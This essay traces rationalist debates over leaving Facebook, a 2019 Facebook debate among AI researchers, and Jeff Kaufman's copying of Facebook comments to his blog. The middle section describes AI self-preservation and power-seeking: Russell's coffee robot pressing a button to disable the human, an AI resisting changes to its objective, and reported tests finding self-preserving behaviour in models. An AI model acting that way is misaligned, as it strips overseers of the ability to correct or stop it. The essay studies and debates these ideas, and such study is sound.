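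Achmiz thought it was a mistake to look for a replacement. In Achmiz's analogy, people were using Facebook like a Swiss army knife to chop vegetables and saw beams, when they needed a kitchen knife and a saw. The third participant compared Facebook to a kitchen whose owner keeps rearranging the shelves to sell you things, and argued that buying one better cupboard doesn't help much if it has to stand in a different house from the food. In this participant's view, Facebook was valuable because everybody was there for every purpose, and particularly because it let people "spam almost exactly the right people" with things they might or might not care about.

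Separate tools may have suited essays, but they were a poorer substitute for casual contact. In another LessWrong exchange about social media, one person said that friends with a deep connection will stay in touch by any means available, but that lighter connections, such as former classmates, would vanish without an easy way to keep up with them. Achmiz replied that he read widely and had plenty of friends without using any social network, and that if people could now find each other only on Facebook, Facebook was to blame. He compared it to an apple-seller who murders the local growers, burns their orchards and then offers fruit to the survivors. That may be a fair account of how Facebook became necessary, but it doesn't help someone reach former classmates who are all on Facebook.

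One commenter thought the discussion underestimated leadership, because a crowd agreeing that something should exist doesn't get it built. Yudkowsky had created the first LessWrong because he had a vision, and a small team had just done the same with the second, so the commenter thought LessWrong was surely the alternative to Facebook. A member of that team declined the role, saying that LessWrong was trying to be a place for careful intellectual work and that it would be very hard to also make it a place to hang out, make plans and settle quarrels. On another occasion, a member of the team guessed that making the site's meetup pages as good as Facebook's would take one to three months of work, and that Facebook's casualness would be harder to copy.

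### Staying, leaving and moving on

When Mowshowitz returned to the subject in 2019, he had persuaded a number of friends and readers to give up Facebook, which he called possible but "damn hard". He now wanted the law to require large platforms to let other programs show users their feeds in any order they liked and post replies for them. People who used RSS readers could then have followed Facebook discussions there, and neither they nor the Facebook users would have had to change their habits. He guessed that if governments banned the big platforms outright, the disruption would last about a week and life would improve within months. He did not recommend a ban, because of what a government might do with that power.

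One commenter on his post had left Facebook and Tumblr the previous November and reported never missing either. They had given their contact details to anyone who asked, and a school friend they had not spoken to in years sent them a postcard from Japan. But their housemates still used Facebook and told them about events, which felt "kind of like cheating". They had also surveyed organisers and members of rationalist meetups about how groups in different cities should keep in touch. A clear majority wanted a Facebook group, and running one would have meant rejoining Facebook.

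Mowshowitz's post prompted someone to ask on the Effective Altruism Forum whether effective altruists should leave Facebook together. The main answer began, "No. Why would we do that?" The respondent argued that many people made their plans on Facebook and would be less likely to stay involved if the movement left. If the official groups closed, newcomers searching for effective altruism might instead find Dank EA Memes, a group for jokes. The respondent added that quarrels in the groups were seldom worse than awkward moments in person, and had seen no evidence that they harmed the movement as a whole.

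The respondent blocked their news feed, kept the app off their phone, and compared Facebook to good sourdough bread, which they bought only on special occasions because they would otherwise eat too much of it. Another participant urged everybody to block the feed, saying that more than 99 percent of Facebook's value came from groups, messages and the occasional invitation. A third enjoyed the feed and saw nothing special in a company trying to influence people, since schools and friends did it too. The respondent's answer covered recruitment, civility and harm to members, but not whether anyone would be able to find the movement's discussions later. For Mowshowitz, that concern had been a reason to leave even for people who could control their use of the site.

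Academic philosophers were having a similar argument. *Problems with Philosophy on Facebook* (2020), published on the blog Daily Nous, reported the philosopher Helen De Cruz's view that participation in serious philosophy blogs had fallen as Facebook grew more popular. Daily Nous asked the editors of those blogs whether they had seen the same thing, and offered to host more discussions of philosophical questions itself. The timing of the two trends doesn't show that one caused the other, and LessWrong's decline had several other causes.

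The rationalists never made the kind of coordinated departure from Facebook that the tool was meant to arrange. They dispersed again, much as they had after 2013. Mowshowitz still writes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, now mostly about AI, and copies his posts to LessWrong, where activity recovered after the relaunch. Yudkowsky argues mainly on X (formerly Twitter). Much everyday discussion has moved to Slack and Discord, which Mowshowitz had advised people to use sparingly. People without an invitation usually can't read those discussions either.

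## A 2019 debate among AI researchers that was copied out of Facebook

People outside the rationalist community also argued about AI risk on Facebook. In September 2019, more than two years after Mowshowitz urged people to leave the site, several leading AI researchers debated there whether an advanced AI system would seek power or resist being switched off. The rationalists' busiest years on Facebook had passed by then, but the debate is unusually well preserved because two websites published long copies of it.

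The debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that Scientific American published on 26 September. Zador is a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University. LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion beneath it. Russell co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks.

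### Evolution and instrumental convergence

Zador and LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply the goals. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals gain social rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop such an instinct. As an example of intelligence without a drive to dominate, Zador and LeCun cited female Asian elephants, which are very intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. The two researchers were more worried about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

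This shows that evolution can produce a survival instinct, but it doesn't rule out other sources. A Facebook user called Elliot Olds pointed to one. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from making money, and would seek power, because power would help it make more. Olds told LeCun that he had never seen him address this point directly.

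Olds was describing instrumental convergence, the idea that a few instrumental goals, including staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so very different agents are likely to pursue them. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as a person might save money to buy a house.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the standard definition of instrumental convergence, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines the claim that power is useful for many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. The second claim does not follow from the first. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The fear of an AI catastrophe also requires that AI systems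 would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

### Russell's coffee robot

Russell put Olds's point into mathematical form using a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions, chance partly determines what happens next, and the agent collects rewards. In his example, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot's best plan necessarily includes pressing the button, although nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

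Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and there is a 10 percent chance that the human will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot allows this, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it presses the button first, it is sure to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. Even if the risk is only one in a thousand, the robot still presses the button, because 1 is more than 0.999. Any gain is enough, because the calculation doesn't include the human's welfare.

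Zador asked who had said that killing people was the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that killed people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them, and that an omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. In the example, a 20 percent chance that retaliation prevents the robot from getting the coffee lowers the value of pressing the button to 0.8, so the robot would do better to leave the human alone.

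Russell replied sarcastically that Zador was denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right that Zador had changed the problem, though a real robot's situation would be more like Zador's version. But retaliation deters only a robot that is too weak to avoid it. A more capable robot that reduced the risk to 5 percent would have an expected reward of 0.95 and would press the button. Russell also noted that a robot with a force field around its off switch is one of the things researchers like him are trying to avoid.

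### LeCun's safeguards

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. Russell and LeCun had already argued through the press. In 2017, Vanity Fair quoted Russell as saying that LeCun's denial of a self-preservation instinct in machines was "simply and mathematically false". LeCun replied to Bengio that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

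He first observed that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a single cup. But suppose the robot must bring a cup every morning for 100 days, with a 1 percent chance each day that somebody switches it off for good before that day's delivery. On average it would deliver about 63 cups if it allowed the shutdown and 100 if it prevented it.

LeCun's main answer was that designers would put safeguards into the objective, just as they put brakes in cars. With a penalty of 100 for harming a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − 100 = −99, and the robot won't do it. But the penalty doesn't cover locking the human out of the room, which still raises the expected reward from 0.9 to 1. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write down one by one, and that companies have strong incentives to sell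 AI before it is safe enough. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that aligning machines with human values was still a research challenge, but she was more optimistic than Russell and saw no reason why anyone would build a robot that treated coffee as worth a human life.

LeCun also wanted people to be able to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong. He expected this to be much easier than controlling people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can influence people's behaviour only through education and laws. This was his most important proposal, but Russell's argument applies to it too. A robot that cares only about coffee has as much reason to resist an update that would make it fetch tea as it has to resist being switched off. The proposal therefore works only if the robot is also willing to let people change its objective.

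LeCun would rely on force if everything else failed. He argued that a very intelligent machine would be large and use a lot of power, and so be vulnerable to attack, and that a virus can kill a person despite having negligible intelligence. He also claimed that a second machine built only to disable the first would win every time if it had similar computing resources. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that such defenders would be armed and might have the wrong values themselves. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

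When Bengio suggested that a future AI might foil people's attempts to set its objective, LeCun proposed having an equally powerful AI set the objective. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, for example, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the first network keeps producing the same kind of output because it has found something the discriminator accepts. An AI trained to satisfy an imperfect judge of its morals might likewise learn what the judge accepts instead of how to behave well.

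### Facebook's own objective

LeCun cited his employer, Facebook, as an organisation that had corrected its objectives. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, he wrote, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It now favoured posts shared by friends over material directly from publishers.

Russell thought this proved his point. Facebook's software was powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, even though it was not especially intelligent, and Facebook had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun called the episode unremarkable, saying that people correct bad side effects whenever they emerge. The example supports both Russell's claim that competent people choose bad objectives and LeCun's claim that they can fix them. It offers little evidence about a system that could interfere with the repair.

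LeCun also maintained that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but he argued that they had pursued profit so effectively that they outwitted everyone else. The example refutes LeCun's claim if climate change really is an existential threat, but Russell said only that many people consider it one, or nearly one.

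### Logic and engineering

The researchers disagreed little about logic. In Russell's model, even a robot without a survival instinct has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and LeCun didn't deny this. Zador had questioned whether the model resembled the world, and calculations within the model can't settle that question.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify the dispute by asking what is best for an agent across many possible rewards. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour tends to involve seeking power. In a simplified example, an agent can reach one outcome if people switch it off and three others if they don't. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one its reward favours most, staying on is better for the agent in three cases out of four.

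The theorem makes it harder to dismiss power-seeking as a rare exception, but it doesn't refute LeCun. Designers don't choose objectives at random, and the theorem is about optimal behaviour, which training may not produce. LeCun had argued in the thread that existing AI systems are trained in advance and then carry out their tasks without regard to the objective. Turner himself later warned against assuming that a system pursues whatever its training rewards.

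The remaining disagreement was about engineering practice. By the end, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He believed they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective people could not change. Russell wanted to abandon fixed objectives altogether. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes his alternative, in which a machine is uncertain about its true objective, so it defers to people and lets them switch it off.

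Suppose a robot assigns an 80 percent chance to its plan being worth 1 to its owner and a 20 percent chance to its being worth −2. If the robot blocks its off switch and carries out the plan, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner turns it off only when the plan is harmful, the expected value is 0.8. The robot therefore has a reason to stay correctable, but this reason disappears if it becomes certain of its objective or finds another way to learn what its owner wants.

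Bengio's position was between the two. He thought it reasonable to expect that researchers would learn to align AI with human values, but was not sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. With nearly 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of almost 8 million lives. Bengio also worried that a single greedy or careless person might release a dangerous AI, and that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to react. He thought no person, company or AI should have too much power. In a 2023 public debate, he argued against LeCun that AI research poses an existential threat.

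Another reason LeCun wasn't worried in 2019 was that he saw no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for pursuing an objective in the real world. Until one appeared, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Researchers have since tested AI models for self-preserving behaviour and found some. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cautions that these results don't show a survival drive like an animal's. It reports a suggestion by Palisade researchers that the behaviour comes partly from training on maths and coding problems, which mainly rewards correct answers and may teach models to get around obstacles. If so, Russell was right that AI can resist shutdown without an evolved instinct, though LeCun and Zador were right that it lacks one.

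Thorstad gives some evidence for Rossi's optimism. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. However, a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do while pursuing a task. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as something that happens only under certain conditions, and measures how often signs of it appear in models' responses. Such measurements are more useful than another argument about whether instrumental convergence must happen.

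### Two copies of one thread

Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, published the better-known copy, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers. He wrote that he wanted to preserve the conversation and let people discuss it further. He improved the formatting, corrected some typos, and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted.

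Pace did not mention asking for permission first. The Facebook post was public and readable without logging in. LessWrong users later considered which 2019 posts to include in a book. Pace said that if they chose this one, he would try to find the participants and ask for legal permission, which he evidently thought a book required and a web page did not.

The other copy, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, is on a French blog. It includes an exchange, missing from Pace's version, about the physical limits of intelligence, in which LeCun first used the comparison with a virus. But it leaves out Rossi and Mallah, and so omits the argument that there are too many exceptions to write down. The blogger acknowledged cutting many participants for clarity and linked to the original.

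Where the two copies overlap, the wording is nearly identical. The French one has a misspelling that Pace's does not, which suggests that the blogger copied from Facebook rather than LessWrong. Together they are good evidence of what people wrote, and unlike the Future of Life Institute's copy of Yudkowsky's AlphaGo essay, they include the argument in the comments. They are less reliable about who was answering whom. Neither gives the times of the comments, and at one point Russell calls something LeCun wrote "a very weak argument" without quoting it. Judging from the rest of his comment, he probably meant the remark about angels.

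### What people did with the copies

Between October 2019 and January 2023, more than 30 posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Pace's transcript. They include a list of prominent people who doubt that AI will kill everyone, a review of the year's alignment research, and the post in which Turner introduced his early results on power-seeking. One LessWrong user valued the transcript for showing the thinking of AI experts who were not worried about alignment. The user called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have found the discussion without the transcript.

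Turner, who was working on his theory when the debate took place, opposed including the debate in the book. He thought the participants were confused, hardly anybody had changed their mind, and newcomers might end up confused too. The Facebook comments survive on two websites. The most detailed commentary on them, Turner's line-by-line check of the arguments, is apparently gone, because he kept it in a Google document under a university account that he lost access to in 2022.

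Copying also caused a mistake in an academic paper. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a statement that value alignment "is not a solved problem and may be intractable", and cites the French copy with Bengio as its author. Bengio wrote those words to summarise Russell's concern. In his next comment, he gave his own view, that it seemed reasonable to expect a solution. Readers who follow the reference can see this context in the copy, but someone who read only Yampolskiy's paper would take Bengio for a pessimist.

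Recent work on the subject relies more on formal publications. Thorstad takes his definition from Bostrom's 2012 paper and his example of a badly chosen objective from Russell's 2019 book. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments of people who disagree about AI risk, attributes views to LeCun that closely resemble his 2019 comments. He still holds that social species have a hardwired desire to dominate, that people have no significant incentive to build it into AI, and that good AI systems can be used against rogue ones. He also expects AI to improve gradually, which would give people time to add guardrails.

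### What Facebook contributed

The main participants were not LessWrong regulars, and Pace said that he had never before seen them really have this conversation. Facebook made it easy because LeCun's post was public. Olds could question one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and Russell could answer LeCun directly instead of through a journalist. Bengio could summarise both sides and have them respond, and LeCun promptly corrected Bengio's account of the defensive machines.

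LeCun had also shared the article on Twitter, where PennNETS (2019), a University of Pennsylvania account, reposted it. But Russell's comment on climate change alone would have taken about four tweets. LessWrong allowed long comments, but its readers were not always welcoming. One who read the transcript wondered whether someone who argued so badly could be clever enough to build anything dangerous. The comment no longer appeared on the Alignment Forum after a discussion of how such sniping might put off researchers with other views.

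LeCun worked at Facebook and the discussion was under his own post, so it doesn't show that Facebook generally attracted senior researchers to arguments about AI risk. But the discussion continued on Facebook even after the transcript appeared. LeCun shared the LessWrong page there, and Zador discussed it with Rob Bensinger of MIRI in the comments. A reader who had found the debate through LessWrong used the original thread to tell Bengio about a relevant paper. Pace's transcript includes neither of these additions.

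## Copying Facebook threads to the open web: Jeff Kaufman's blog, 2011 to 2024

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist and programmer, has used software since 2011 to copy Facebook discussions of his own posts, whereas Pace copied one debate by hand. Kaufman publishes each post on his blog, shares it on Facebook and other sites, and displays the comments from those sites beneath the original. This is close to what Achmiz thought Yudkowsky should have done. Kaufman's short posts about the software, usually written after he changed or repaired it, give a first-hand account of what it took to keep Facebook comments readable on the open web for more than thirteen years.

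### Fetching comments through the API

Kaufman at first used Facebook and Google Plus, Google's social network at the time, as his comment section. This saved him from building one, but it split the discussion, and some of his readers refused to use Facebook. In August 2011, he wrote a program to bring the Facebook comments to his blog through the API, Facebook's interface for other software (*External Comment Integration*, 2011).

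Kaufman did not want readers to have to log in to Facebook, and his blog's host did not let him run programs on its server, so he put the program on a different server. When somebody opened a post, their browser contacted that server, which requested the comments from Facebook using an access token, a kind of password tied to Kaufman's account. The program formatted the comments for the web page, and the browser inserted them below the post. Kaufman had to enter each post's Facebook ID number himself. Google Plus had no API yet, so he added its comments later.

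Every visit to a post sent a new request to Facebook, so a popular post could overwhelm the program and leave everyone without comments. The program also waited for both Facebook and Google Plus before displaying anything, so a failure at either one left the whole section blank. Kaufman's *External Comment Integration Rewrite* (2012) describes how he fixed both problems that July. The new version fetched each site's comments separately, added LessWrong and Reddit, and stored a copy of the comments for five minutes. If 600 people opened a post in that time, the program would send Facebook one request instead of 600. Later the same day he changed it again so that readers saw the stored comments immediately while the program checked for newer ones.

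If someone deleted a comment on Facebook, it would normally disappear from the blog when the cache next refreshed. This was good for the commenter's privacy, but it meant that the blog could also lose any comments Facebook stopped supplying. In March 2013 Kaufman noticed that the API no longer returned comments on Notes, Facebook's format for longer posts, which he had used until August 2011. In early 2011 an ordinary status update still had to be shorter than 420 characters, so an essay needed a Note.

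Kaufman noticed the gap while the comments were still on Facebook, so he could scrape them, or extract their text from the web pages. He saved the text in a file and had the blog read from that. Nobody was adding comments to the old Notes any more, so he considered a static copy "a fine compromise".

### Other people's words

The program could also read things that Kaufman's friends had shared with him but not with the public. In *Facebook Privacy and Apps* (2011), Kaufman explained that an app approved by one person could read much of what that person's friends let them see. His friends had not approved his program, but they could keep their comments from it only by turning off all apps on their accounts, which also disabled Facebook's chat. Comments by people who did this appeared on Facebook but not on the blog, so blog readers might see replies to comments that were missing.

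One person worried that the program would make it easier to connect their Facebook account with their offline identity, but did not want to lose chat. Kaufman put them on a list of people whose comments the program would skip, and offered to add anyone else who asked.

More people found out about the copies in 2014. Google had begun running more of the code that loads web pages' contents, so it could now index the comments on Kaufman's blog. People who searched for their own names were surprised to find remarks they had made on Facebook. Kaufman also learned that many others had apparently avoided commenting because they did not want their full names linked to his posts. In *Comments Are Now First Names* (2014), he announced that he had shortened commenters' names to first names on both old and new comments. This would be less clear when two people called Ben argued, but he thought it was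 worth it if more people felt comfortable commenting. He also offered to use initials or a nickname, or to leave someone out entirely.

These people had relied on their comments being hard to find, though they had not objected to being read on Facebook. *On Social Spaces* describes a similar reliance. Using only first names kept a search for someone's full name from leading to the blog, but a friend could still recognise who was speaking. People also had to discover the copy before they could ask Kaufman to remove them from it. Asking everyone beforehand would have been fairer, but a few unanswered messages could have left gaps throughout a thread.

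By October 2019, Kaufman was using first names for comments from Facebook and Google Plus and full names for those from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Where someone had asked him to remove their comments, the blog displayed a notice of the request, so readers could at least tell that the next person was replying to something.

Kaufman copied only comments that anyone could read without an account. The author of a Facebook post chooses its audience. As Renton explains in *Twitter, Facebook and the Expectation of Privacy*, comments inherit the post's audience, so a commenter who dislikes that audience can only stay silent. Replies to Kaufman's public posts were therefore public too, so copying them did not show them to anyone Facebook was keeping out, whereas copying a friends-only thread would have.

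His 2011 program might have been technically able to read friends-only threads, because it used his account. The later versions did not log in, so they could not read these threads, and a lot of discussion was out of reach. "Friends only" was the most common privacy setting among the long-standing Facebook users in Mondal (2019). The median participant had four times as many friends in 2018 as in 2009, which meant that many more people could read an old friends-only post.

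### Facebook restricts the API

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through a quiz app. The app had collected information about its users' friends, using the kind of access Kaufman described in 2011. On 4 April Schroepfer (2018), Facebook's chief technology officer, announced new limits in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* and estimated that the scandal had affected up to 87 million people.

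Until that day, any app could read the posts and comments on any business's or public figure's Page. From then on, developers needed Facebook's approval. An app for a group needed approval from both Facebook and a group administrator. Even then, it could not identify who had written a post or comment without that member's permission, so a copy of a group discussion might not show who had said what.

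According to *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018), existing apps lost access to the API for groups the day the change was announced, and Facebook also removed the function that let programs search for pages, groups and people.

The restrictions ended Facebook support in Bridgy, a service that did for many bloggers roughly what Kaufman's program did for him. *Turning off Facebook for Bridgy*, a post by the service's developer, says that Bridgy largely stopped receiving comments on 24 May. It could still read comments by its own users, but these were only a tiny fraction of the total. The developer thought the restrictions were "arguably the right idea" and looked for a way around them. Scraping seemed impossible at first because Facebook required a login even for public posts. Bridgy then asked users to forward Facebook's emails about new comments, but many could not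 get Facebook to send any. Later the developer managed to scrape the mobile site, until Facebook repeatedly blocked the program or limited its requests. Disguising it as an ordinary browser and changing its network address did not help for long.

Kaufman's task was much smaller because he needed only the comments on his own posts and could wait for them, while Bridgy had to keep checking for all its users. He seems to have repaired his program around this time, because he wrote in October 2019 that it had broken again about a year after his last fix.

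### Scraping without an account

Kaufman's *Comments are back!* (2019) reports that his connections to almost every site, not only Facebook, were broken that autumn. Google had closed Google Plus, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had moved to software that did not support his old method, and his programs for Reddit and the discussion site Hacker News had stopped working.

The new software at LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had an API, so Kaufman could again show their comments on his blog almost immediately. For Google Plus he could only display his last backup. For Facebook he wrote a program using Selenium, a tool that operates a web browser automatically, to open his posts without logging in and save the public comments. He had no system yet for updating this archive and expected new comments to take weeks to arrive. In 2011 people could follow a Facebook discussion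 on his blog as it happened, but by 2019 it would probably be over before they saw it.

In 2018, Bridgy's developer found that public posts required a login, but a year later Kaufman could read his without one. Facebook may have changed its rules in between, or it may have applied different rules to the pages each man tried. Any project that relies on scraping faces this uncertainty, because Facebook never promised to keep the pages readable by programs.

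In November 2024 Kaufman wrote another program, which collected the comments from a public post's page. According to his *Exporting Facebook Comments, Again* (2024), Facebook still showed all the comments on a public post to visitors without an account, once they had dismissed a popup and clicked "show more" and "see replies" a few times. He called his earlier scripts "quite brittle" because they relied on details of the page that Facebook could change at any time, and he did not consider the new program a permanent solution either.

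Unlike the earlier copies, the 2024 ones omit the time of each comment and the link to it on Facebook, because Kaufman could not find an easy way to extract them. As a result, readers may not be able to tell whether somebody objected before or after he corrected a post, and it is harder to check the copy against the original. He also had to use names instead of account numbers to identify people who had opted out. The program may therefore start copying someone's comments again if they change their name, and it may hide comments by a different person who has the same name as someone on the list.

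Still, he went back to June 2019 and fetched the comments for every post that was missing them. Some had been absent from his blog for five years, but he could recover them because they were still public on Facebook.

Kaufman was still sharing the text of his posts on Facebook in May 2025, when he began copying them to Substack, a newsletter platform. Substack did not seem to offer a good way to automate this. He wrote in *Cross-posting to Substack* (2025) that if he had to figure out how the site worked internally himself, he would start with the comments, since "I always want to rehost comments".

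Facebook offered a tool that let people comment on other websites using their Facebook accounts. Yudkowsky could have used it to carry out Achmiz's proposal that he start a blog with Facebook logins. But according to Meta's *Comments Plugin*, the company would discontinue the tool on 10 February 2026, after which the comment box would shrink to zero by zero pixels. A blog that relied on the tool would have lost its comment section that day. Kaufman's saved copies did not depend on it.

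### Finding a public post

Kaufman always knew which threads he wanted to copy, but other people had to find a thread first, and for part of the 2010s many of them could not search Facebook posts by keyword. infoDOCKET's *Facebook Once Again Allows Users to Search for Specific Posts* (2014) reports that Facebook removed its earlier post search when it introduced Graph Search in January 2013. Graph Search handled requests such as "My friends who live in New York". According to Search Engine Land's *Facebook Search Finally Lets You Search For Posts Again*, it was available only in US English, and people who used Facebook in other languages kept the old search. Someone using Facebook in German might therefore have been able to find an argument about AI that someone using it in US English could not.

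Later in 2013 Facebook began letting a small group of Graph Search users search posts and comments. *Graph Search Now Includes Posts and Status Updates* (Facebook, 2013) gives "Posts I commented on" as an example, a search that would have helped anyone trying to find an old debate. Keyword search came back more widely in December 2014. In *Updates to Facebook Search*, Stocky (2014) wrote that users had told the company that finding posts they had seen before mattered most. But the results came from friends and from people and pages the user followed.

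In the 2014 example, the student looking for the engineer's post about switching off an AI system would therefore have had to wait until that December if he followed her, or until the October 2015 update, which added strangers' public posts, if he did not. Even then he would have had to guess words she had used. The update also let users go from a widely shared link to public posts about it, so he might have found discussions of a popular article more easily than an essay she had written directly on Facebook.

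Google could index only what Facebook showed to logged-out visitors, and it might never load comments that appear only after a click. The surprise of Kaufman's commenters in 2014 suggests that Google had not led people to the same remarks on Facebook, even though they were public there.

### Saving a page

Web archives faced similar limits. Archive-It, a service run by the non-profit library Internet Archive, lets institutions choose pages to preserve. Archive-It says its crawlers, the programs that visit and save pages, cannot reach Facebook content that requires a login. It recommends running a crawl of a Facebook page for at least a day, because a shorter one is unlikely to collect enough data to display the page later.

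Users could give the crawler a Facebook login, but Archive-It stopped recommending this in its *Facebook update*. A crawler that logs in might save material not meant for the public, and Facebook restricts automated logins. Archive-It had also found that it could now save more of the public view, more consistently, without a login. Its *Important Update* reported that some crawls ran into captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out programs.

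Even a successful crawl may not produce a readable thread. An archive usually stores each piece of a page under its web address. *Archiving Facebook*, a discussion on the forum of the web-archiving project Webrecorder, explains that Facebook loads many pieces from the same address and distinguishes them by data that the browser sends with each request. If an archive has saved 50 pieces under one address, and one of them contains the replies to a comment, it can't select that piece when a reader clicks "see replies" unless it also saved the request data and can match it. The replies may therefore be in the archive but unreadable on the page.

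### Deletion and data exports

None of these methods can recover a thread that is no longer on Facebook. Deleting a post also deletes everyone's comments on it, and closing an account can remove the user's comments from discussions on other people's profiles. The wiki of IndieWeb, a community of people who publish on their own websites, describes two ways to close an account as of January 2018. Deactivating an account hid the profile but kept the data, and the user could restore everything by logging in. Deleting it removed the user's photos, comments and other contributions after a 14-day period in which the user could change their mind.

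Bachl found that about 18 percent of what users had written on German political Facebook pages was gone within eight months, according to *Systematically Monitoring Social Media* (Stier, Bleier and colleagues, 2018). Only 2.3 percent of the posts by politicians and parties had disappeared. At the 18 percent rate, if deletions were independent of each other, an exchange of three comments would have about a 55 percent chance (0.82³) of surviving intact.

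Rationalist threads probably lost comments at a different rate, since political pages attract abuse that moderators remove, but there is probably a similar gap between the two figures elsewhere. People who publish for an audience have a reason to keep their posts up that people who reply may not have. An old thread can therefore look complete even when replies are missing, because the essay at the top is still there.

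Facebook users can download their own data, but this does not preserve a conversation either, because the download generally leaves out what others wrote in the same thread. In April 2021 Facebook began letting users transfer their posts and Notes directly to Google Docs, Blogger or WordPress (MacRumors, 2021). Nieman Lab (2021) expected this to be more useful for archiving than for publishing in real time. Yudkowsky could have used it to move his AlphaGo essay to a blog, but not Hanson's comments, which were part of Hanson's data. The participants in a thread could in principle rebuild it by combining their downloads, if all of them still had accounts and were willing to help.

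### Researchers' access

Even under the older, less restrictive API rules, Stier and colleagues could collect public pages but not closed groups or conversations between friends. They found Facebook accounts for 2,109 of the 2,516 candidates but could retrieve data for only 1,011. Many of the others used personal profiles or private accounts instead of Pages. A similar study of rationalists would have missed Yudkowsky's profile for the same reason.

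Before April 2018, researchers could use the API to collect all the posts on a public page, however old, except those already deleted. Stier and colleagues therefore collected the comments on each post eight days after it appeared, when most of the activity was over. They collected again after the campaign, but reported the first collection once they learned how much material such late collections miss. They could not publish the posts because of privacy rules and Facebook's ownership of the data. Instead, they published a list of accounts so that other researchers could collect whatever material had not since disappeared.

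The 2018 restrictions made that much harder. Internet Policy Review's *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* argued that closing the API would bring Facebook good publicity while making it less transparent. In 2021 The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* recalled that collecting any page's public posts had been very easy just a few years before. In 2023 Meta introduced the Meta Content Library, where approved researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can search public posts. It does not cover friends-only posts or private groups, and it is meant for research, so a blogger who wants to republish the comments on his own posts still has to scrape them.
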